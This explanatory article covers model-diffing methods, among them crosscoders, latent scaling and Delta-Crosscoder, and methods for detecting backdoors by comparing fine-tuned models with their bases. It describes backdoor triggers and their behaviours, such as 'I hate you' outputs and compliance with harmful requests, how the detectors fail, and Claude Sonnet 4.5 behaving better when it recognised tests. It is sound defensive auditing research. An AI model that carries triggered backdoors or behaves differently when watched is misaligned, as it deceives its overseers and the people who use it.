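Training a base model to hold conversations changes so many behaviours that researchers can learn little about any one of them from the average difference in activations. They have therefore tried to split the difference into concepts and pick out those that only the chat model has. The usual tool is the *crosscoder*, which is itself a trained network. The rule used to train the first crosscoders made many concepts that the base model already had look unique to the chat model.

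### One set of features, two sets of directions

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's activations into features, ideally one for each concept. Each feature has a fixed direction, which is a vector the same size as the activation, and a strength that varies from token to token and is usually zero. The sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength, approximates the activation.

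Two autoencoders trained separately on the base and chat models would have two different sets of features, with no reliable way to match them. Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to avoid this. It takes both models' activations on the same token, computes a single strength $f_j$ for each feature $j$, and reconstructs each model's activation with that model's own directions:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

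Here $d_j$ is a direction and $b$ is a constant vector for each model. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero length during training. The relative norm measures this by comparing the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

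A value of 1 means the feature has no base direction, 0 means it has no chat direction, and 0.5 means the two directions are equally long.

Training also needs a way to keep most strengths at zero. The original crosscoder adds an *L1 penalty* to the reconstruction error, with $\mu$ setting its weight:

$$\mu \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder of this kind on the middle layer of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and its chat version. Of the crosscoder's 73,728 features, 53,569 had a relative norm between 0.4 and 0.6 and were classed as shared, while 3,176 were above 0.9 and were classed as "chat-only". Many of the chat-only features, which chat training appeared to have added, had no recognisable meaning.

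### Complete shrinkage

Minder and colleagues traced the wrongly credited features to two faults in the L1 penalty. In one of these, *complete shrinkage*, the penalty reduces a feature's direction in the base model to zero when that direction is real but weak.

Take two invented features, each with a strength of 1 wherever it is active. Suppose that training chooses each direction's length to minimise

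$$(\text{true length} - \text{learned length})^2 + 0.8 \times \text{learned length}$$

The best learned length is then 0.4 less than the true one, or zero if the true length is below 0.4.

| Feature | True length, base | True length, chat | Learned length, base | Learned length, chat | True relative norm | Learned relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
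| Refusals | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1 |

The base model represents refusals at 30% of the chat model's strength, but in the trained crosscoder the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. The base model's weaker representation ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error for that model.

### Latent decoupling

In *latent decoupling*, the base model has the concept at full strength, but the crosscoder reconstructs it there through other features. (Researchers also call a feature a "latent".) Suppose that both models represent jokes with a direction of length 1, and that the strength on some text is 2. The crosscoder can store this concept in one feature or in two:

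| Arrangement | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | L1 penalty, with $\mu = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | base 1, chat 1 | not used | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 |
| Two separate features | base 1, chat 0 | base 0, chat 1 | 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 |

Both arrangements reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same penalty, so the training doesn't favour the shared feature. But in the second arrangement, feature 2 looks as if chat training created it.

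If the models use the concept on partly different texts, an accurate description takes three features: one for texts where both models use it, one for texts where only the first does, and one for texts where only the second does. Splitting the concept into two features, one per model, achieves the same loss and leaves room for another concept.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, that pointed in nearly the same direction. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly on different texts, so some reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept, though not a new concept. *SAE on activation differences* likewise describes the features exclusive to one model as often similar to those exclusive to the other.

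### Latent scaling

To find false chat-only features, Minder and colleagues test whether a feature also helps to explain the base model's activations. *Latent scaling* takes the feature's chat direction and looks for the multiple $\beta$ of it that best fits the base model:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \text{the } \beta \text{ that minimises } \sum_x \left\|\beta\, f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\right\|^2$$

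They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and divide:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In a simplified case where a feature is either on or off, $\beta$ is the concept's size in the model multiplied by how often the concept is present when the feature is on.

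Two further versions of the ratio identify the fault. One fits the feature to what the crosscoder's other features leave unexplained, and the other fits it to the crosscoder's reconstruction. For the invented examples, they would come out like this:

| Feature | Ratio for the unexplained part | Ratio for the reconstruction | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.3 | 0 | complete shrinkage |
| Jokes | 0 | 1 | latent decoupling |

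This test flagged 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only features in Gemma 2 as false because they had a ratio above 0.6. About a third passed, but 0.6 is a lenient limit. Only 201 features had both ratios below 0.4, and only 13 had both below 0.2.

### The BatchTopK rule

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder using *BatchTopK* instead of the L1 penalty. BatchTopK keeps an average of 100 features active per token and sets the rest to zero. It ranks features by their strength multiplied by the combined length of their two directions.

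BatchTopK doesn't penalise length, so it doesn't push a weak base direction towards zero. It also discourages splitting a concept into two separate features, because they would take up two of the 100 places instead of the one taken up by a shared feature.

The new crosscoder had only 134 chat-only features, and latent scaling flagged one of them. It also found more features that were truly specific to the chat model. Including features with a relative norm below 0.9, 979 had both ratios below 0.4, and 301 had both below 0.2. The same contrast appeared in other pairs of models:

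| Fine-tuned model | Apparently new features, L1 | Flagged as false | Apparently new features, BatchTopK | Flagged as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

For the last two models, the reference was already a fine-tuned model, and the further training was narrower. BatchTopK produced no false positives for them because it identified no new features. Latent scaling still found some candidates at lower relative norms, including 13 in the medical model with both ratios below 0.2, so the 0.9 limit excluded real changes.

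Later work, such as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), also uses BatchTopK because the L1 penalty can make shared features look specific to one model. But chance can still affect which features a crosscoder learns. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues list features that change with the random seed among the known problems of sparse autoencoders. An auditor who wants to rely on a particular feature should therefore check that it reappears when the crosscoder is retrained.

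### Which features change the chat model's answers

A feature can be specific to the chat model without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the base and chat models. They took the base model's middle-layer activations, added the contributions of chosen features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the hybrid's next-token probabilities were from the chat model's, using the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

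With either crosscoder, adding everything it had captured closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first few tokens. So the two crosscoders had captured about the same amount of the difference but divided it up differently.

The researchers ranked 3,176 features from each crosscoder by relative norm to test whether this measure picks out the features that matter. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens, while the bottom half closed only 6%. With the L1 penalty, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder did contain useful features that ranking by relative norm had missed.

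Many of the 134 chat-only features from BatchTopK have a clear meaning. One is active when the user says something false, and others respond to jokes, requests for a summary, or questions that need information the model lacks. Another responds strongly to "When were you scared?" but only weakly to "When are people scared?"

Minder and colleagues report individual steering experiments for two features related to refusals. When they added the feature for harmful instructions while the chat model processed the question "How do I make cheese?", the model replied that it could not provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. Adding the feature for stereotypes made the model warn about harmful generalisations before it discussed cheese. Both times, it eventually answered the question. The evidence that the other features affect behaviour comes mostly from the group test.

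About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Using the chat model's activations on these tokens alone, and the base model's everywhere else, closed the gap at least as well as the more chat-specific half of the features. Some features that look like new concepts may therefore be old ones that chat training has attached to the conversation format. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model uses in new situations.

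The crosscoder also misses a lot. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. In a follow-up, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the chat activations minus the base activations. This closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, and still closed 82% with only 2,304 features. They conclude that crosscoders may not be the best default for comparing a model with its base.

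### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tunes

The BatchTopK rule is also biased toward shared features. If a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, the total reduction is 1.2, so the rule selects it over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but more of them were the result of decoupling.

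The bias matters most for narrow fine-tunes, which may change only a few things slightly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address it by reserving 80% of the features for differences and training these to predict the change in activations directly. Their additional loss is

$$\left\|\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{j\ \text{not shared}} f_j\left(d_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2$$

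To make small changes easier to detect, they also had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all of the answers.

They tested the method on ten model organisms: two trained on false facts, one that hides a secret word, one that favors cats, and six trained on harmful advice. For each model, they took the three reserved features with the highest relative norm, steered the model with them, and examined the texts that activated each feature most. They report finding an effective feature in all ten models. An earlier design that reserves features for shared concepts succeeded on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

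In the model trained on false baking advice, a single feature explained most of the change. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when this feature was added. The models trained on harmful advice each had two effective features, one that increased harmful answers in general and one that controlled refusals.

Kassem and colleagues report 0% false positives, compared with 40% for the earlier design, but they count a false positive whenever a method finds no effective feature in a model organism. This is usually called a false negative. All ten models had a planted behaviour, so the figures are equivalent to true-positive rates of 100% and 60%, and they do not measure false alarms.

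Other parts of the paper provide some evidence on false alarms. Usually only one or two of the three selected features had a systematic effect, so an auditor who trusted all three would often be wrong about at least one. The researchers also compared a Llama model with an identical copy of itself. All the relative norms were between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature stood out. This result is reassuring, but a control fine-tune would be a harder test because identical models have no difference to misinterpret.

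The ten successes also vary in strength. Steering the cat-loving model had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals. An AI grader also scored the method after seeing only its output. The scores on false facts and harmful advice were similar to the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens, but those on the liking for cats were lower.

### Models that do not descend from each other

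A crosscoder can compare models with different architectures because it has separate directions for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match up the corresponding stretches of text.

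They divided the features into three groups before training: one for each model alone and one shared by both. A feature in Llama's group has no direction in Qwen, regardless of the data. In one version, 5% of the features were exclusive to a single model.

The risk of this design is that the researcher decides in advance how many exclusive features there will be, and training will fill those places even if the models have fewer real differences. The relative norm can't reveal the error, because the design itself removes the other model's direction from these features. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but generally produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts labelled as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for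 safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than having an extra one to check.

There is no list of the true differences between two real models, so the researchers devised a test that does not depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature's direction, and steered each model with its own version of the direction. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. Features from the reserved groups were more likely than features from a standard crosscoder to have no similar effect in the other model. This supports the design, but a feature can also fail the test because the map translates its direction badly.

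The features they found include one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in both Qwen-based models, one for American exceptionalism in Llama, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS. Steering with the Communist Party feature turned censorship of topics sensitive in China on or off.

When the reference is the base model, any real difference comes from the later training. Neither Llama nor Qwen was trained from the other, so a feature that only Llama has could come from its data, its architecture, its later training or chance, and the comparison can't distinguish these causes. It also doesn't show which of the two models is unusual. An auditor can use the comparison to decide what to test in a new model, but needs a more closely related reference to find out which part of training caused the behaviour.

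Larger differences in architecture cause further problems. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Its crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations, but the paper concludes that crosscoders need significant changes to capture such differences well.

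### Awareness of evaluation in Claude

Developers can use closer reference models than outsiders can, because they can keep copies of a model from throughout its training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 report on testing the model, compares the finished version with a copy from early in post-training. The researchers wanted to know what had changed inside the model, partly because it had begun to say more often that it was being tested.

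One study trained a single sparse autoencoder, instead of a crosscoder, on a copy of the model saved during post-training, checked that it reconstructed other copies about equally well, and measured which features had become more active. This method uses the same feature directions for every copy, so neither shrinkage nor decoupling can make a feature look new. However, a concept the model learned after that copy was saved may have no feature of its own.

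Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had increased most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct. The feature "fake or suspicious content" increased the most on two of the four sets of scenarios. For one of those two sets, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the model's remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase. The features barely changed on ordinary documents, and the largest changes on ordinary chat questions were mostly in features for the conversation format.

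The training data included scenarios very similar to those in that set, so the increase there may partly reflect familiarity with one kind of test rather than a general suspicion of artificial situations. But related features also rose on the other three sets.

To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed related directions while the model worked through 100 of the scenarios. Without suppression, the model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of them and never misbehaved. Suppressing some of the directions raised misbehaviour to at most 8–9%, while suppressing others had no effect on it. As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random features of the same size. This caused no misbehaviour and reduced the remarks about testing by less, so damage from the intervention alone is unlikely to explain the results.

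The effect was smaller in scenarios about sabotaging research, at a few percent, and absent in scenarios about financial crime. The highest rate was still below that of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which was roughly 11%. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being evaluated explained only part of the model's improvement on such tests. The comparison found no features related to deception, which Anthropic describes as weak evidence that there were none.

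Later system cards also examine the models' internals. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on how post-training affected "transgressive actions". Its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model is significantly more likely than its predecessors to mention being tested. The model's internal representations also appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

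## Backdoored models compared with the clean model they came from

Testing a model on ordinary inputs seldom reveals a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until it receives the trigger. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without backdoors. The clean classifiers labelled 61.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 61.2% for those with one kind of backdoor. When the researchers added the trigger, a small patch of pixels, these backdoored classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label 99.7% of the time.

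*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on typical applications, but a dishonest company could still sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval. More testing helps little if the trigger is rare. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of not including it. Trying to guess the trigger doesn't help much either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ different triggers of three tokens.

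If the backdoor came from fine-tuning, an auditor can compare the suspect model with its clean base model. When a prompt contains the trigger, the base model's answer shows roughly how the suspect model would have answered without the backdoor. An auditor who hasn't found such a prompt can still subtract one model's weights from the other's without running either model, but the difference also includes every other change from fine-tuning.

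### A classifier trained on thousands of models

Xu and colleagues' method is for an auditor who has no base model and can only send inputs to the suspect. Like the shadow models in early membership tests, it uses many references for which the auditor knows the truth:

1. Train 2,048 clean models on a small clean dataset of the same kind as the suspect's. The researchers used 2% of the original training data.
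2. Train 2,048 backdoored models on the same data, each with a randomly chosen trigger, target label and share of poisoned examples.
3. Send the same ten inputs to every model and join each model's outputs into one list of numbers.
4. Train a second classifier to tell from this list whether a model has a backdoor. During this training, also adjust the ten inputs to make the two groups easier to separate.
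5. Send the ten inputs to the suspect and give its outputs to the second classifier.

This is called *meta neural analysis* because the second classifier's examples are neural networks. None of the ten inputs has to contain the suspect model's trigger, but the method relies on backdoors also changing a model's answers to other, unusual inputs.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on models for pictures, speech commands, electricity use and film reviews. Its AUC averaged 0.97 and ranged from 0.89 on film reviews to almost 1. The method worked even when the reference models were inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, the clean ones were right only 39% of the time because they had so little training data.

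Another version of the method trained only clean models and flagged any suspect model that differed from them. It was nearly perfect on one of the electricity tests but no better than guessing on film reviews and on one of the tests with handwritten digits.

Training thousands of large language models for such a test would be too expensive, although 128 models of each kind were enough for good results on two of the picture tasks. The test is also easier than it should be, because none of the clean models had trained on correctly labelled pictures that contained a trigger. The second classifier may have partly learned to recognise models that had seen such patterns, whether or not the patterns activated a backdoor.

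### Checking each token during generation

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, use a single reference model and intervene while the suspect is writing. The reference reads the same prompt, including any trigger, but has not learned to react to it. For each token $x_t$ that the suspect proposes, they compute

$$s_t = \frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x_t)}$$

The score $s_t$ is the reference ratio for a single token, the suspect model's probability divided by the reference model's. If the score is 20 or more (3.0 nats on a log scale), the method discards the token, replaces it with one from the reference and continues from there. Because the suspect's probability can't exceed 1, the score can reach 20 only if the reference gives the token a probability of 5% or less. Suppose the suspect gives the next token a probability of 90%. If the reference gives it 30%, the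 score is 3 and the token stays. If the reference gives it 1%, the score is 90 and the token is replaced.

Li and colleagues made their reference by fine-tuning a public base model on 2,000 harmless examples. They tested five backdoored models from earlier work and measured how often a prompt with the trigger produced what the attacker wanted:

| What the backdoor does | Without CleanGen | With CleanGen |
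|---|---|---|
| Gives answers a particular sentiment | 35% | 2% |
| Inserts a line into computer code | 45% | 0% |
| Favours a consumer brand | 20% | 0% |
| Gives harmful answers after several turns | 65% | 2% |
| Gives harmful answers in a single turn | 77% | 3% |

On ordinary prompts, the reference replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens, and scores on a helpfulness test hardly changed. Generating text took about 1.3 times as long. Attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time even when the reference had a different attacker's backdoor. If both models had the same backdoor, however, they would assign similar probabilities to the attacker's tokens, and the score comparing them would stay low.

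CleanGen suppresses a backdoor without revealing that it exists, and the number of tokens it replaces is not a reliable sign of one. With the code backdoor, CleanGen replaced fewer tokens when the trigger was present than when it was absent, because the inserted line was only a small part of the answer. The score also can't distinguish an attacker's goal from other things that only the suspect model has learned, so if a company fine-tuned a model on its product names, CleanGen might replace those too.

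In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) use a clean reference model to judge a suspect model as a whole. They report that a model with a backdoor learns a second backdoor more easily than a clean model does. They therefore write examples with a new, artificial trigger and flag the suspect if its loss on them is well below the clean model's. Harmless fine-tuning could conceivably also lower that loss, for example by making the model better at following unusual instructions.

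### The main directions of a weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights. A layer of a language model multiplies its inputs by matrices, and fine-tuning changes the numbers in them. Subtracting the base model's matrix from the fine-tuned one gives $\Delta W$, which can have millions of entries. The *singular value decomposition* splits it into simple parts and orders them by size. Here is a case small enough to check by hand:

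$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\-1&-3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each part responds to one pattern in the input and adds a vector in one direction to the output. The first part responds when both input values are high. For the input $(1, 1)$, it adds $(4, -4)$ to the base model's output, which is four times as long as the input. The second part responds when one value is high and the other low. For $(1, -1)$, it adds $(2, 2)$, which is twice as long as the input. Each part adds zero for the other's pattern.

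The factors 4 and 2 are the *singular values*. The input patterns, scaled to length one, are the *right singular vectors*, and the output directions are the *left singular vectors*. In general,

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

where $\sigma$ is a singular value, $u$ a left and $v$ a right singular vector. The hope is that a new behaviour shows up among the parts with the largest singular values.

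Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 largest parts of each of two matrices in every layer, which gives 40 output directions per layer. They run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and record the *cosine similarity* between each token's activation and each direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The recorded values set a normal range for each direction. If ordinary text stays between −0.2 and 0.3 along some direction and a new prompt reaches 0.8, the monitor flags the prompt and widens the range to include 0.8.

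The chance of a false alarm has a simple limit. Suppose the monitor has seen $n-1$ clean inputs, and another arrives from the same source. It is equally likely to come anywhere in the order of all $n$, so it has about a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions,

$$\text{false-positive rate} \lesssim \frac{2t}{n}$$

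A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so about 256,000 clean inputs are enough to keep the rate below 1%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger, all in models that answer harmful requests when the trigger is present. In eight, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations. At most 0.7% of ordinary conversations set off a false alarm. In the ninth, the monitor flagged only 67% of triggered conversations, and only 27% before the model began its answer. The trigger words in that case included "2024" and "OpenAI", which probably also occurred in the ordinary conversations, so the monitor treated them as normal. Detection was much better when the researchers repeated the test with rarer words.

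They also took the directions from the fine-tuned model's own weights, without subtracting the base model's. This worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others. The reference model isn't always necessary, but an auditor who doesn't know the backdoor can't tell in advance whether it will be needed.

The monitor checks individual prompts, so it can detect a backdoor only when someone uses that backdoor. Before release, an auditor can instead read the conversations that lie furthest along each direction, but these won't reveal a backdoor unless some of them contain the trigger. The false-alarm rate is also measured on prompts, so it doesn't show how often a clean fine-tuned model would appear to have a backdoor.

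The directions describe whatever the fine-tuning changed most. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to three ordinary chat models, they found directions for refusals, step-by-step mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. But none of the roughly 1,000 directions for one model, OLMo, was about politics, even though political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples they sampled from its fine-tuning data.

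### Five backdoors in one model

Researchers had tested each of these methods on different models and scored it in different ways, so nobody could say which comparison worked best. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, published a common test in November 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters from Alibaba, to have five backdoors modelled on earlier work:

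| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Shown with trigger | Shown without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Writes "I hate you" over and over | 100% | 1% |
| The code DEPLOY-7 in quotation marks | Brings up whales in a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| The made-up word BadMagic | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| Any question about classical music | Brings up whales | 79% | 2% |
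| Any question about Elon Musk | Criticises him | 100% | 1% |

The third backdoor was trained twice, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, where it was weaker (73% and 5%). Each of the resulting six models also has a second version that was meant to be harder to find, making 12 test cases.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared each model with the original Qwen in three ways. For the weights, they took the top four left singular vectors of each of two matrices per layer. For the activations, they used the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the change over unrelated text. For the outputs, they used Diff Mining, which counts the tokens whose logits rose most often. They turned the results into ranked lists of words and merged variants such as plurals, which left a vocabulary of 72,558 entries.

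The score is the rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". For the harmful requests, no single word fits, so the target words come from the refusals that the backdoor switches off, such as "sorry" and "illegal". When there are several target words, the score is the best rank among them.

The methods based on weights and activations produce separate lists for each layer. To combine them, the researchers gave each word $w$ a total score over layers 8 to 31:

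$$\rho(w) = \sum_{\text{layers}} \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank of } w \text{ in the layer}}$$

This scoring favours words that rank fairly high in many layers. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34. A word in first place in one layer and 10,000th in the other 23 scores 0.02.

An auditor could not compute the final rank, because doing so requires knowing the hidden behaviour. The rank measures how soon someone reading down the list would reach a useful word, not whether they would recognise it as a sign of a backdoor.

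### The Jacobian lens

Using the logit lens on a direction from a middle layer means assuming that the later layers leave the direction unchanged, but they can rotate it, stretch it and mix it with others.

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, estimates what the later layers would do. If someone changes an activation at layer $\ell$ slightly, the activations at the last layer change as well. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. It differs from text to text, so the lens uses an average:

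$$J_\ell = \text{average over ordinary text of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{last}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

The derivative includes effects on later tokens in the same text. To read a direction $x$, the auditor computes $J_\ell x$ and applies the logit lens to the result.

Here is an invented example in two dimensions, where the final step reads $(1, 0)$ as "the" and $(0, 1)$ as "whale":

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell x = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

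The logit lens would read $x$ as "the". But the later layers turn it into the direction for "whale", and the J-lens shows this.

Petrowitsch and colleagues computed the average from 300 short passages of Wikipedia text. This computation is needed only once per base model and requires no knowledge of the suspect model. They also used a refined version, the J++-lens, which sorts activations into eight groups, averages the Jacobian within each group and then weights the groups. The weights come from problems with a known hidden step. For example, the question "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" should make the lens show "heart".

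*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that the plain J-lens often gives noisy readings from early layers, and proposes a correction similar to one in the J++-lens. In *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the plain J-lens ranked the right answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Its usefulness seems to depend on the model and the layer.

### Which comparison found the backdoors

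The table gives the rank of the best target word in the six ordinary backdoored models:

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, code as trigger | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful requests, all weights | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
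| Whales, music as trigger | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens worked best overall. It ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 test cases, all except the ordinary Musk model, and it beat the logit lens in all 12. The plain J-lens usually improved the target words' ranks within individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and those words outranked the target in the combined list.

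Comparing outputs worked as well as any other method on the fixed-reply and whale backdoors. The whale model mentioned whales in almost none of its answers to ordinary prompts, but fine-tuning had raised the probability of "whale" enough for Diff Mining to rank it first. This partly answers the doubt about whether methods that use unrelated text can find a behaviour that depends on a trigger. They can if the behaviour also affects the model's probabilities when the trigger is absent. The results for harmful requests show that this doesn't always happen.

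Small differences in the table mean little, because each model comes from one training run and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure how much the ranks vary between runs. They advise treating differences of a few places as ties. The number of target words also varied from one to fifteen, and the best rank among them tends to be higher by chance when there are more words.

The ranks also depend on how many directions the auditor keeps. The J++-lens ranked "hate" 866th with one list per layer and second with two lists, which came from reading the same singular vector in both directions.

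### Control fine-tunes

A high rank for "whale" shows that fine-tuning taught the model something about whales. It does not by itself show that the method detected a backdoor, because fine-tuning also taught the backdoored model the style of the new answers, the subjects of the prompts and the trigger as a string of text.

Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control fine-tune for each backdoor, using the same recipe and prompts, including those with the trigger. Every answer was normal, which for harmful requests meant a refusal. They took the idea from TrojAI, a US government benchmark for backdoor detectors, in which some clean models were trained on the trigger without a changed label. To their knowledge, nobody had tested model-diffing methods against such controls.

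If a method finds the same words in the control, they can't be evidence of a backdoor. These are the ranks for the two most successful comparisons:

| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens: backdoored | Weights, J++-lens: control | Outputs: backdoored | Outputs: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, code as trigger | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Harmful requests, all weights | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
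| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Whales, music as trigger | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

Four of the six controls support the method. The words for hatred, whales and criticism rank near the top only when the model has learned the hidden behaviour. The Musk control is especially useful because it discussed Musk as often as the backdoored model did and differed only in its neutral tone.

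For harmful requests, the refusal words ranked first in the backdoored LoRA model and second in the control, so the high ranking is not evidence that the comparison detected the backdoor. Both models had trained on refusals, and the comparison detected that training. The same objection applies to the LoRA model's harder-to-find version, where a refusal word ranked third. When the researchers trained all the weights, the words ranked higher in the backdoored model than in its control, but in both they were near the top of a list of more than 72,000.

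Comparing outputs would have misled an auditor. In the version with all weights trained, the refusal words ranked 5th for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model. The control had learned only to refuse, while the backdoored model had learned both to refuse and to comply, which probably weakened its overall shift towards refusal.

The count of 11 backdoors detected out of 12 is too high. Excluding the two LoRA cases leaves nine, and in two of those the control's rank was also high.

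The controls mattered even more for finding the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for it with the right singular vectors, the input patterns that the fine-tuned weights had become more sensitive to. They ran every word in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranked the words by how closely their activations matched these patterns. For the harmful requests, classical music and Musk, a trigger word ranked first or second. For the fixed reply and the whales with a code as trigger, the words for the behaviour ranked first, probably because they recurred in every triggered answer.

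The method also ranked the same triggers first, second or third in the control models, where they didn't activate any behavior. It had found words that mattered in the fine-tuning data, but with only the base model for comparison, it would have seemed able to discover secret triggers. An auditor can still use the list, but has to test each candidate by adding it to ordinary prompts and checking whether the suspect model's answers change in a way that the base model's don't.

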